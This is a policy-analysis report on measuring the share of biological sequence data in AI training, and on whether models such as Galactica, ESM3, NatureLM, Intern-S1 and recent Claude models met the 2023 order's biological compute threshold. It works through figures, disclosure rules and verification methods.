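Sequences' share of the training compute differs from their share of the tokens when some kinds of data pass through more parameters than others. Suppose the developer builds a model in which DNA goes through a part with 1 billion parameters and text through a part with 10 billion. Training then takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the DNA and 2.4 × 10^22 for the text, so sequences account for 11% of the compute but 56% of the tokens. The shares can also differ in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, if DNA tokens use more or fewer parameters than text tokens.

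The formula also leaves out attention, which takes more operations per token as inputs get longer. A model that trains on DNA in stretches of 100,000 tokens and on text in stretches of 4,000 uses more operations on each DNA token than the formula implies. A developer might also freeze some parameters during one stage, which removes the operations needed to update them, or enlarge the model partway through training. To find the compute share in any of these cases, an assessor has to add up the operations stage by stage.

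Tokens processed are a safer basis than compute share for models that combine a small DNA component with a large text component. The DNA component can learn a great deal about genomes with little compute, and the example shows how the text component would then make DNA a small share of the total. Compute share does have the advantage that the order's other test is already in FLOP.

### Records that settle the share

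An assessor with access to a developer's files needs the data manifest, sampling weights, tokenizer and training log. The manifest lists the datasets with their versions and sizes, and the sampling weights show how often training draws from each dataset. The assessor uses the tokenizer to convert letters and words into token counts, and the training log to find the total number of tokens processed.

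Suppose the log for the invented corpus records 225,000 training steps of 4 million tokens each, or 900 billion tokens in all. If DNA has a sampling weight of 0.556, the model processed about 500 billion DNA tokens. The tokenized DNA dataset contains 167 billion, so the model went through it about three times. The assessor should check whether the weights apply to tokens or to records, because a weight of 0.556 per record would give DNA a higher share of tokens if the DNA records were longer than the documents.

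*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a way to keep such records so that others can check them. The developer signs statements about the training run, including dataset identifiers and versions, sampling policies, training code and a checksum of the logs. Software ties the statements to a digital fingerprint of the finished model file, so nobody can attach them to another model undetected. The signature shows who made the statements and which file they describe. It doesn't show that the statements are true, but a developer who signs false ones leaves evidence of having done so.

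### What developers have to publish

The European Union requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on its market to publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose model handles only proteins may well not have to publish one, because such a model is hardly general-purpose. For models trained on both sequences and other data, the summary may not be enough to determine which is primary, because the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) expressly does not require the exact mix of data sources.

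Providers instead choose one of three size ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The invented corpus falls in the middle range, and it would do so whether 1% or 99% of it was DNA. The template has separate boxes for images, audio, video and "other" data, but it has no rule on whether a string of DNA letters counts as text. A provider who chose "other" would have to give an approximate size and a unit, which would help a good deal in estimating the share of DNA.

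Two other parts of the template limit its use for measuring sequence share. Providers report the size of the data after cleaning but before training, so the figure doesn't count repeated use of the data during training, and they don't have to disclose their tokenization method. A more useful requirement is that providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public training data of the same type. If a summary lists a large DNA archive under text, an assessor knows that the archive exceeded 3% of the public text data, but not by how much.

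Compliance has been patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of January 12, 2026. Enforcement began on August 2, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and many more summaries appeared. The AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now counts 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. It grades most summaries from the largest developers C or C+ for transparency. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used.

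Even a developer that favours openness can complete the form without revealing the proportions of its training data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models. It reports 17 trillion text tokens, names the tokenizer and lists the main datasets, but doesn't give the amount of data from each. The institute also links to a full list of its pretraining datasets and is releasing the data and preparation code. An outsider should be able to work out the proportions from these, but few commercial developers publish as much.

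European regulators can see more than the public. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code published by the European Commission, commits signatories to keep fuller documentation for ten years after a model's release and to give it to the EU's AI Office in confidence on request. According to Dastra, a compliance software company that reproduces the form, developers state the size of the training data to one or two significant figures and define the unit, as in 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. This total doesn't show how much of the data is biological sequence, but under the code the office can request any additional information it needs for its work. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026.

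California's law covers generative AI offered to the public in the state, whether or not it is general-purpose, so it may cover a public protein generator that the EU rule would not. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" that includes the sources of the data, the types of data points and their number, "which may be in general ranges". The listed items do not include data shares, sampling weights or the tokenizer.

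The law may not require figures for each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that the legislature dropped an earlier requirement to describe each dataset, partly to protect trade secrets. Some developers may therefore argue that a single summary covering all their datasets is enough, though the firm thinks this arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose. If those developers are right, a developer could list a protein database beside a web archive without indicating which is larger.

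### Technical checks on training data

Researchers are developing ways to check claims about training data without relying on the developer's word. Some methods need the developer's cooperation, and others try to infer the mix of training data from the trained model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first locks in the dataset and the model's parameters with cryptographic commitments and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, which in principle could be the share of the data that is biological sequence.

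*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar idea called distributional attestation, in which a developer certifies a statistical property of the training data without showing any examples. This would suit a sequence-data definition well, because the definition depends on the proportion of sequence data rather than on any particular sequence. The auditor would still need a program that reliably distinguishes biological sequences from other strings.

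According to the survey, researchers have only begun to formalise and prototype proofs of training. Some early work measures which parts of training take the most computation to prove. An assessor probably can't yet demand such a proof for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

Other methods don't require access to the training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the tokenizer, which developers often release. Many tokenizers are built by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was. The method takes samples of each candidate type of data and finds the proportions that best explain that order. For Meta's language model Llama 3, it estimated that 48% of the tokenizer's training text was not English and 30% was code.

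The estimate describes the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. Apertus 1.5, for instance, uses a tokenizer built on one from the French company Mistral, so the merges may reflect Mistral's data more than the Swiss institute's. The method also doesn't work when a tokenizer simply gives each amino acid or DNA letter its own token, because such a tokenizer has no merges.

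Another method, data proportion detection, infers the training mix from a model's outputs. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), it combines the proportions of different kinds of output with a formula that relates the training mix to the model's errors. The survey suggests that such methods could give outsiders a rough profile of a closed model. That might be enough to tell 5% sequence data from 80%, but an assessor should not rely on it to tell 45% from 55%. A developer could also train a model to refuse requests for sequences, which would make sequences rarer in its outputs without changing the data it had already learned from.

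In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called for tools to detect highly sensitive biological data in a training set, and noted that they would matter if reporting duties depended on the type of data. Such tools could reveal a dangerous dataset, which may be more useful for security than a percentage, but they would not measure what share of the training data is biological sequences.

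### When the developer does not disclose the mix

A regulator with legal powers should ask for the manifest, sampling weights, tokenizer and log, and can accept them in confidence. Anyone else has to calculate the highest and lowest shares of sequence data that fit the known facts, then check whether both are above half or both below it.

Suppose a developer reveals that a model trained on 1 trillion letters of DNA and 4 trillion tokens of text, but doesn't disclose the tokenizer or the number of passes over each dataset. With one letter per token and a single pass over both, sequences make up 20% of the training data. With three passes over the DNA and one over the text, they make up 43%. Larger DNA tokens would lower both figures. The assessor can conclude that sequences make up less than half of the training data unless the model went through the DNA at least four times as often as the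 text. If there were only 400 billion text tokens, as in the original corpus, the share after a single pass over both could be anywhere from 29% to 71% depending on the tokenizer, so the assessor would need to know which one was used.

The amount of existing sequence data also limits how much of a large model's training data can be sequences. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences with an average length of 200 amino acids, or 1.4 trillion tokens at one per amino acid. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens in total and saw every known protein once, proteins would make up 14% of its data. To reach half of the same total, it would have to train on each protein almost four times. This limit rises as databases grow, and it does not apply to DNA data, which is far more plentiful.

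If the range still includes half, the model should be classified as "undetermined". A rule could go further and presume that a model meets the definition unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers hold the records, so the burden would fall on the people best able to meet it. However, a general presumption would catch many ordinary language models whose developers keep their data secret for commercial reasons. A more reasonable rule would apply the presumption only when a developer lists a large sequence dataset or markets the model for work on proteins or DNA.

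### The planned mix or the final mix

The mix can change during training. Suppose a developer plans to train on 1 trillion tokens, 40% of them sequences. After 700 billion tokens, tests show weak results on proteins, and the developer switches to sequences alone for the remaining 300 billion. The model has then processed 580 billion sequence tokens, or 58% of the total, so it meets the definition even though it would not have under the original plan.

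The final mix should decide the classification, because the order covers a model that "was trained" on primarily sequence data. The planned mix still matters for the reports on training plans that section 4.2(a) required. A workable rule would classify a model by its planned mix at the start and require a new calculation whenever the developer changes the sampling weights enough to change the classification. If the developer releases a version saved partway through the run, its sequence share should include only the tokens processed by then.

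Some models have no obvious final data mix because their developers keep training them. xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model that clearly met the 2023 definition, was still being trained when a July 2023 preprint described it. The European Commission handles this by having providers update their training-data summaries every six months when they train a released model on additional data, or sooner if the change is significant. A sequence-data definition could use the same schedule, with the share of sequence data calculated from all tokens processed since training began.

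## General language models with sequences in their training text

Almost any large collection of web pages and scientific papers contains some DNA and protein sequences, because scientists publish them. Developers sometimes add protein databases or whole genomes. A general language model trained on such a mixture almost always falls outside the 2023 definition, since sequences make up far less than half of its data. But a very large training run can still include more sequence data than most protein models train on.

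### Text about biology is not sequence data

A textbook chapter on protein folding contains no sequence data, even though a model may learn a lot about proteins from it. If a paper prints the 300 amino acids of a new enzyme, an assessor should count those 300 letters as sequence data and the thousands of words around them as ordinary text.

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a science language model from Meta whose training documents include one for human collagen. That document opens with a string of amino acid letters, followed by annotations and references, and only the string counts as biological sequence data on the strict reading.

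Biology papers could arguably be counted too, since they can explain what a sequence does, which the letters alone cannot. But counting them would stretch the wording a long way and could change the outcome. About 29 billion of the 106 billion tokens in Galactica's corpus come from biomedical papers and abstracts in four of its sources. Counting these along with the sequences would raise the qualifying share of the corpus from below 1% to 28%, high enough for a regulator to try the looser *Agnew* reading, under which a substantial minority can be "primary".

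A model marketed for protein research may have learned mostly from English text. *LiveProteinBench* (2025), a benchmark for protein science, compares general language models with three "domain-specific" ones and says the latter typically train on a vast amount of scientific literature, along with patents and specialised databases.

### Galactica-120B

The largest version of Galactica has 120 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 450 billion tokens, which is about 4.25 passes through the corpus. The usual formula gives:

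6 × 1.2 × 10^11 parameters × 4.5 × 10^11 tokens = 3.24 × 10^23 FLOP

Galactica's training compute is more than three times the biological threshold and about 1/300 of the general one, so its classification depends entirely on whether it was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

Scientific papers supply 83% of the corpus, and most of the rest is code and reference works. Documents from the protein database UniProt contain 0.6 billion tokens, and those from RefSeq, a US government collection of reference genomes, contain 0.1 billion. Together they make up 0.66% of the corpus's 106 billion tokens. Sequences alone account for less, because the UniProt figure includes annotations. Counting every token from the corpus's scientific databases as sequence data, including chemical formulas and exoplanet data, would raise the share to only 2%.

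The choice of unit does not matter here either. Galactica gives each amino acid or DNA letter its own token, while a token of English covers about four characters, so counting characters instead of tokens would lower the share of sequence data to roughly 0.2%.

Epoch AI concluded that Galactica-120B probably fell outside the rule. The model had enough training compute, and its data included UniProt and RefSeq, but biological data were not the majority. The other readings of "primarily" lead to the same answer, because papers are by far the largest part of the corpus and sequence data, at 0.66%, are not a substantial minority.

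Meta deliberately kept the share of sequences low to avoid biasing the model towards them over language. Taylor and colleagues used only about half a million reviewed proteins, out of the 227 million then in UniProt, and only the protein-coding genes of the human genome. They wrote that future work could relax this limit. Assuming 300 amino acids per protein, all 227 million would have added 68 billion tokens and brought sequences to about 39% of the corpus. Sequences can therefore make up fairly close to half of a language model's training data when the corpus is small and specialised.

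Very little of Galactica's training computation went to biological sequences. If training repeated every source equally, about 3 billion of the 450 billion tokens came from UniProt and RefSeq, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2% of the biological threshold. Leaving Galactica out of the reporting rule therefore seems reasonable.

### Epoch AI's gap argument

The result is harder to defend for larger models. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence without having to report it under the biological clause. The argument starts from two estimates, and the cost in compute follows from them:

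1. A training run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses about 10 trillion tokens.
2. The roughly 7 billion known protein sequences make 1.4 trillion tokens.
3. Adding them to the 10 trillion gives a corpus of 11.4 trillion tokens, of which sequences are 12.3%.
4. In a dense model, sequences then take 12.3% of the compute, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The general model would use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on proteins, which is twelve times the biological threshold and twice the compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B, the protein model that clearly met the definition. By the formula, the general model would have about 146 billion parameters. A protein-only model of the same size, trained once on the same proteins, would use the same amount of compute. Its developer would have to report it, but the general model's developer would not, because the general model also trained on 10 trillion tokens of text.

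The table applies the 12.3% share to training runs of different sizes.

| Total training compute (FLOP) | Compute spent on proteins (FLOP) | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | No |
| 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | No |
| 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes, as a general model |

With this mix, the gap runs from about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, where the protein part alone reaches the biological threshold, to 10^26 FLOP, where reporting is required for every model. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP and Galactica's smaller sequence share of 0.66% would use about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP on sequences, slightly more than xTrimoPGLM-100B used in total.

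Taylor and colleagues noted that GenBank, the main US archive of DNA sequences, held 1.49 trillion letters in August 2022. Adding those letters to the protein data, at one token each, would raise the sequence share to 22% and the compute spent on sequences to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model would still be exempt.

The figure of 1.4 trillion tokens probably overstates the useful data, because many of the 7 billion proteins are closely related and developers usually thin them out before training. Few chatbot developers would want to use an eighth of an expensive training run on proteins unless they expected a real benefit or were diluting the data to avoid the rule. The compute used on sequences also doesn't measure a model's skill with them. Epoch AI wrote only that such models "may match or exceed" smaller, purely biological ones, and that would need to be tested.

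### Which models are above 10^26 FLOP

Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP only after the order was revoked, so while the order was in force, the gap could apply to every released general language model in Epoch AI's records. The strongest models of 2026 are probably above 10^26 FLOP too, given how quickly training runs have grown, but outsiders often cannot check. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count and training data as undisclosed, and the usual formula needs both. The gap therefore matters most for smaller general models, and for large ones whose developers don't publish enough to show whether they are above 10^26 FLOP.

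### Predicting proteins that few people have written about

Some general models now do better than specialised ones on a basic sequence task. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acids. Tu chose 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 families of unknown function, none with more than three papers about it, because the sequences of famous proteins appear in papers so often that a model can reproduce them from memory.

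Each model answered the same questions about shuffled copies of the proteins, which have the same letters in random order. The difference in accuracy between real and shuffled proteins measures how much the model has learned about real sequences.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
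| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein | 7.0 |
| GPT, Gemini and seven open-weight models | General | About 0 to 2.9 |

Claude Fable 5.2 named the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a difference of about 45 points. The comparison is unfair to ESM-2, which normally uses the letters on both sides of a gap. When ESM-2 had both sides, its difference rose to 34.6 points, still below Fable 5.2's.

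Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the latest Claude models on protein sequences in bulk. Two further results support this. The models did better on protein families with more known members, as protein language models do, and they could still predict 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close earlier relative. Memorised papers would not easily explain either result. But Tu's conclusion is an inference from the models' behaviour, and the test cannot show what share of the training data was sequences.

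Sequences almost certainly make up less than half of Fable 5.2's training text, because a large language model's training text would have to repeat every known protein many times to reach half. Fable 5.2 would therefore fall outside the biological clause, even though it beat every open protein model in the test. Tu's results show that a general model can have strong sequence skills, but not that a small share of sequences is enough to produce them, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the share was 0.5% or 15%.

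### Annotating proteins and ranking variants

*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) repeated a sample of Tu's questions on four models and found a weaker effect. Fable 5.2 scored 41.2% on real proteins and 11.8% on shuffled ones at a high reasoning setting, but only 25.0% and 7.4% at a low one. Its published score on the same real-protein questions was 58.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a clear difference between real and shuffled proteins only at the high setting, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon showed none. Mungall and Joachimiak suspect that random variation in the answers and extra text in their prompts lowered the scores, but they did not test this.

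In one practical task, the models received only a protein's sequence and had to name its domains according to Pfam, a catalogue of protein families. Fable 5.2 named at least one domain correctly for 39 of 45 proteins, Opus 5.5 for 35, Neon for 20 and Opus 4.6 for 7. The first three almost never assigned a domain to a shuffled sequence, whereas Opus 4.6 did so for 28 of 60.

Another task used 12 proteins with newly released structures and no close match among earlier ones. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon correctly labelled between 69% and 76% of positions as helix, strand or neither, compared with 57% for the best single guess. When they predicted which amino acids far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein, 19% to 37% of their pairs were right, compared with 2% by chance. None identified the function of more than 5 of the 12 proteins, and they stated their mistakes as confidently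 as their correct answers. Mungall and Joachimiak ran no specialised tools on these proteins, so the scores show ability well above chance but don't establish that the models match AlphaFold or similar models.

On Tu's test, Neon showed no advantage at predicting the next amino acid, yet it could find domains and predict contacts. A near-zero score is therefore weak evidence that a developer left sequences out of the training data.

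Ranking a protein's variants is closer to what protein engineers need. Mungall and Joachimiak summarise PG-LLM, a benchmark in which thirteen general models ranked variants in 276 tasks without tools, alignments or structures. The best general model beat most predictors that use only sequences but scored below the leading specialist. Tu also cites a trial in which GPT-6 Astra matched ESM-2 at ranking variants of SOD1, a well-known human protein. However, it showed almost no sign of sequence training on the little-studied proteins.

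Knowledge from text may account for some of this. The PG-LLM prompts described the laboratory test behind each ranking. A model that has learned from papers what kinds of changes tend to disrupt a protein could apply that knowledge without having trained on a sequence database. If so, a low share of sequence data does not reliably indicate low ability, and measuring the share more accurately would not help.

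### Weaker results on DNA and design

General models have done less well on DNA than on proteins. *GenomeQA* (2026) tested six leading models on 5,200 questions about raw DNA sequences, across six families of tasks. The models could use simple local signals, such as short patterns or the proportion of G and C letters, but struggled with questions that required more complex or indirect inference. The April study predates the Claude models that did best on proteins, so the newest models may do better, but success on proteins does not establish that a general model can interpret a genome.

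General models have also had difficulty designing sequences on their own. *Generalists vs. Specialists*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, tested language models on artificial puzzles that imitate the constraints of designing real molecules. The models struggled when researchers simply prompted them for solutions, but became competitive with, and sometimes better than, a specialised solver when placed inside an optimisation procedure. The puzzles avoid laboratory costs, but a good score on them is not evidence that a model can design a working protein.

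Specialised training does not guarantee good results either. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested general and specialised language models, without tools, on protein tasks written in ordinary language. TxGemma-9B, a model for drug development, correctly answered every question about where in the cell a protein works but none about its molecular function. NatureLM-8×7B scored highest of any model at identifying disulfide bonds, which link parts of a protein, but scored zero at detecting motifs. The general models lost accuracy more gradually than the specialised ones as design requirements accumulated. Some of the specialised models' failures may reflect trouble with the instructions rather than a lack of protein knowledge, so the benchmark is a weak test of what sequence data contribute.

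General models are most useful for design when they can run other software. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Claude used open-source protein models, so these figures measure how well it can run a design project rather than how much it learned from sequences. Opus 4.8 had a difference of only 7.7 points on Tu's test. For protein design, the share of sequences in a language model's training data may matter less than which tools the model can use.

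## Science models that mix sequences with other data

General language models are easy to classify because their training data is mostly text. Models built for science often have no dominant type of data. A protein model may learn from shapes and functions as well as sequences, and a broader science model may add research papers, chemical formulas and materials. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model, meets the 2023 definition under most ways of counting. Microsoft's NatureLM and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1 fall outside it, for different reasons.

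### How ESM3 represents a protein

ESM3 comes from EvolutionaryScale, a US company founded by former members of the Meta team behind ESM-2. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how ESM3 takes any mixture of a protein's sequence, structure and function and predicts the missing parts. In one test, it generated a green fluorescent protein that worked in the laboratory, although only 58% of its amino acids matched those of its closest known relative.

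The model receives each protein as several parallel lists, called tracks, with an entry for every amino acid position. The table follows the supplement to the journal version of the paper (Hayes 2025). The weights show how much an error on each track counts during training.

| Track | What it records at each position | Entries per position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The amino acid | 1 | 1.0 |
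| Structure tokens | The shape of the protein nearby | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coordinates | The location of the backbone atoms | Numbers, not tokens | Input only |
| Secondary structure | One of eight local patterns, such as a helix | 1 | 0.01 |
| Surface exposure | How much of the amino acid is open to water | 1 | 0.01 |
| Function keywords | Terms from databases of protein families | 8 | 0.01 |
| Residue annotations | Labels for functional sites | Up to 16 labels | 0.01 |

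A separate model, trained beforehand, produces ESM3's structure tokens. For each position, it takes the 16 nearest amino acids in space, including the one at that position, and replaces their arrangement with one of 4,096 codes. It receives only the shape, not the amino acid letters, so the tokens do not include the sequence labels found in a structure file.

ESM3 turns the entries at each position into lists of numbers and adds them together, so a protein of 300 amino acids makes about 300 inputs however many tracks are filled. The coordinates enter through an extra step in the first layer. Training then works as follows:

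1. The software hides a random part of each track independently. For the sequence, it hides 30% of the letters on average, but the amount varies widely from one example to the next.
2. It often removes whole tracks as well. Structure tokens are missing from a quarter of examples and function keywords from 90%.
3. The model predicts the hidden entries from whatever remains.
4. The software adds up the weighted errors and adjusts the parameters.

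ESM3 learns to write a sequence for a given protein structure, which is ProteinMPNN's task, when the sequence is hidden during training. When the structure is hidden instead, it learns to predict structure from sequence, as AlphaFold does. The strict reading puts ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold on opposite sides of the definition, and ESM3 does both tasks.

### The sequence share of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale started from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Few had experimentally determined structures, so it added predicted ones. It also used software to derive function keywords from the sequences. Hayes itemises the resulting unique tokens.

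| Kind of token | Billions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 484.4 | 63% |
| Structure | 177.7 | 23% |
| Function annotation | 106.0 | 14% |
| Total | 768.1 | 100% |

On these figures, sequences are a clear majority even under the strict reading. The broad reading counts everything.

A model that generates new sequences for known structures produced about 91 billion of the sequence tokens. If a regulator counted them as other data, the sequence share would drop to 51%.

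The result depends more on how the tracks are counted. The structure total is three times the number of positions in the structure datasets, which suggests that structure tokens, secondary structure and surface exposure were counted separately. The annotation total appears to include only one token per position, although the model receives eight function tokens at each position. Counting all eight would raise the annotation total to 848 billion, cut the sequence share to 32% and make function keywords the largest part. Counting one entry per position for each of the three kinds of data would put the sequence share at 75%.

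The 32% figure is hard to defend because the eight function tokens are a compressed code for one set of keywords, which most inputs lacked. Every training position had an amino acid, whether or not the software hid it. Training also weighted sequence errors twice as heavily as structure-token errors and a hundred times as heavily as function errors. These weights support classifying ESM3 as a sequence model even if "primarily" means "of first importance", though they are only rough evidence because the raw errors on different tracks also differ in size.

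Compute share can't determine whether a model with this design was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The model adds the tracks together before most of the computation begins, so the same operations process the letter, the shape and the keywords at once. Any division of the FLOP among them would be arbitrary.

### Which version used 10^24 FLOP

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 at three sizes and did a second, longer run at the smallest size. Hayes gives the following figures, in which a training token is one position in a protein.

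| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | 0.007 |
| 1.4 billion, longer run | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.027 |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 0.25 |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the compute of the smallest model. This is a mistake. The paper they cite gives that number for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and the usual formula confirms it:

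6 × 98.5 × 10^9 parameters × 1.8 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to train on about 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute, or about 165 passes through the whole dataset.

The mistake matters because anybody can download the small model. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, and kept the larger ones behind an online service. ESM3-open had the longer training run, so it used about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 400 times less than Qureshi and colleagues state. It passes the data test but is far below the 2023 compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues also use the mistaken figure to argue that even the smallest version exceeds a European compute criterion.

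They also write that the core functions are the same in all three sizes. All three handle the same kinds of input and output, but the larger models do much better on hard design problems. Hayes reports a test with 46 tasks, each requiring a protein to hold a set of amino acids in a specified arrangement. With extra training for these tasks and 128 attempts at each, the 98-billion-parameter model solved 66% and a 1.4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. RFdiffusion, which the strict reading excludes, solved 48%. A compute threshold therefore separates the stronger ESM3 models from the weaker ones reasonably well, but it doesn't account for how easily someone can obtain them.

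ESM3-open also shows that sequence share is a poor measure of dangerous content. Before training it, EvolutionaryScale removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled proteins from viruses or from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. These were only about 0.3% of the 3.1 billion sequences in the full dataset, so the filtered and unfiltered models would have almost identical sequence shares. Yet the filtering made the model much less accurate at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins.

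### Whether EvolutionaryScale reported ESM3

EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force. If the biological clause covered "any model" that met its criteria, the largest version of ESM3 was reportable. Unlike xTrimoPGLM-100B, the Chinese protein model that clearly met the definition, ESM3 came from a US company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models above the thresholds, so the duty would have started before the release.

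No public document appears to show whether EvolutionaryScale filed a report. The company did ask outside scientists to review the risks of releasing ESM3-open, and according to Hayes, they unanimously judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks. But that review concerned the small model and was not a report to the government.

The lack of a public record is weak evidence that EvolutionaryScale failed to report, since the order did not require anyone to publish the reports. The company could also have argued that it had nothing to file, because a protein model might not have qualified under the narrower reading of the order, which covers only dual-use foundation models. The Commerce Department was still promising a separate survey for biological models three months after the announcement.

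The team has since moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). In May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced what it calls a "world model of protein biology". The release includes a protein language model, ESMC, and a structure predictor, ESMFold2. An assessor should classify the two separately, because the 2023 order applied to models, and one product can contain several.

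### NatureLM

NatureLM is a single language model that handles text, small molecules, materials, proteins, DNA and RNA as strings. Microsoft's 2025 paper on it describes versions with 1 billion, 8 billion and 46.7 billion parameters and about 143 billion tokens of training data. Most of those tokens appear to come from proteins, DNA and RNA, so NatureLM probably passes the majority test on its own training data.

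It fails the compute test. The 8-billion-parameter version needed:

6 × 8 × 10^9 parameters × 1.43 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fifteenth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The largest version is a mixture-of-experts model that uses roughly 13 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Both would still be below the threshold after several passes through the data.

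Microsoft built NatureLM-8B, the 8-billion-parameter version, by continuing the training of Meta's Llama 3, which had already processed about 15 trillion tokens, according to Cai and colleagues. Including that earlier training brings the total compute to roughly 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold, but the 143 billion new tokens then make up less than 1% of the data. The model therefore fails one of the two tests whether or not the earlier training is counted. It could meet both only if a regulator took the data share from the new training and the compute from both stages. The order gives no basis for this, because it applies both tests to the same training.

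### Intern-S1

Intern-S1 is closer to a general language model. Its 2025 technical report describes a mixture-of-experts model with 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active for each token. Shanghai AI Laboratory built it on Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific fields. This continued training took about:

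6 × 28 × 10^9 active parameters × 5 × 10^12 tokens = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The new training alone exceeds the biological threshold about eightfold, so the classification depends on whether the data is mostly biological sequences. The category "scientific" also covers papers and web pages about physics, chemistry and other subjects. For sequences to reach half of the 5 trillion tokens, nearly all the scientific data would have to be DNA, RNA or protein letters, which is implausible for a model designed to answer questions across the sciences. Counting Qwen3's earlier training would lower the sequence share further.

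Intern-S1 could still have learned a lot from sequences. Training its 28 billion active parameters on about 600 billion sequence tokens, only 12% of its new training data, would take 10^23 FLOP.

The table compares the models. The two majority columns and the largest-part column are based only on the data, and the last column shows the result of the compute test.

| Model and training counted | Sequence share | Majority, strict | Largest part, strict | Majority, broad | Above 10^23 FLOP |
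|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 63% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3-open | About 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NatureLM-8B, new training only | Probably over half | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| NatureLM-8B with Llama 3 | Under 1% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intern-S1, new training only | Probably far below half | No | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |

Only the largest ESM3 model passes both tests.

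### When no kind of data reaches half

Each addition to a science model's training data lowers the share of the data already in it, even if the developer removes nothing. Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of DNA and protein data, then considers adding other scientific data in blocks of 400 billion tokens.

| Training data | Sequence share | Total compute (FLOP) |
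|---|---|---|
| Sequences only | 100% | 1.2 × 10^23 |
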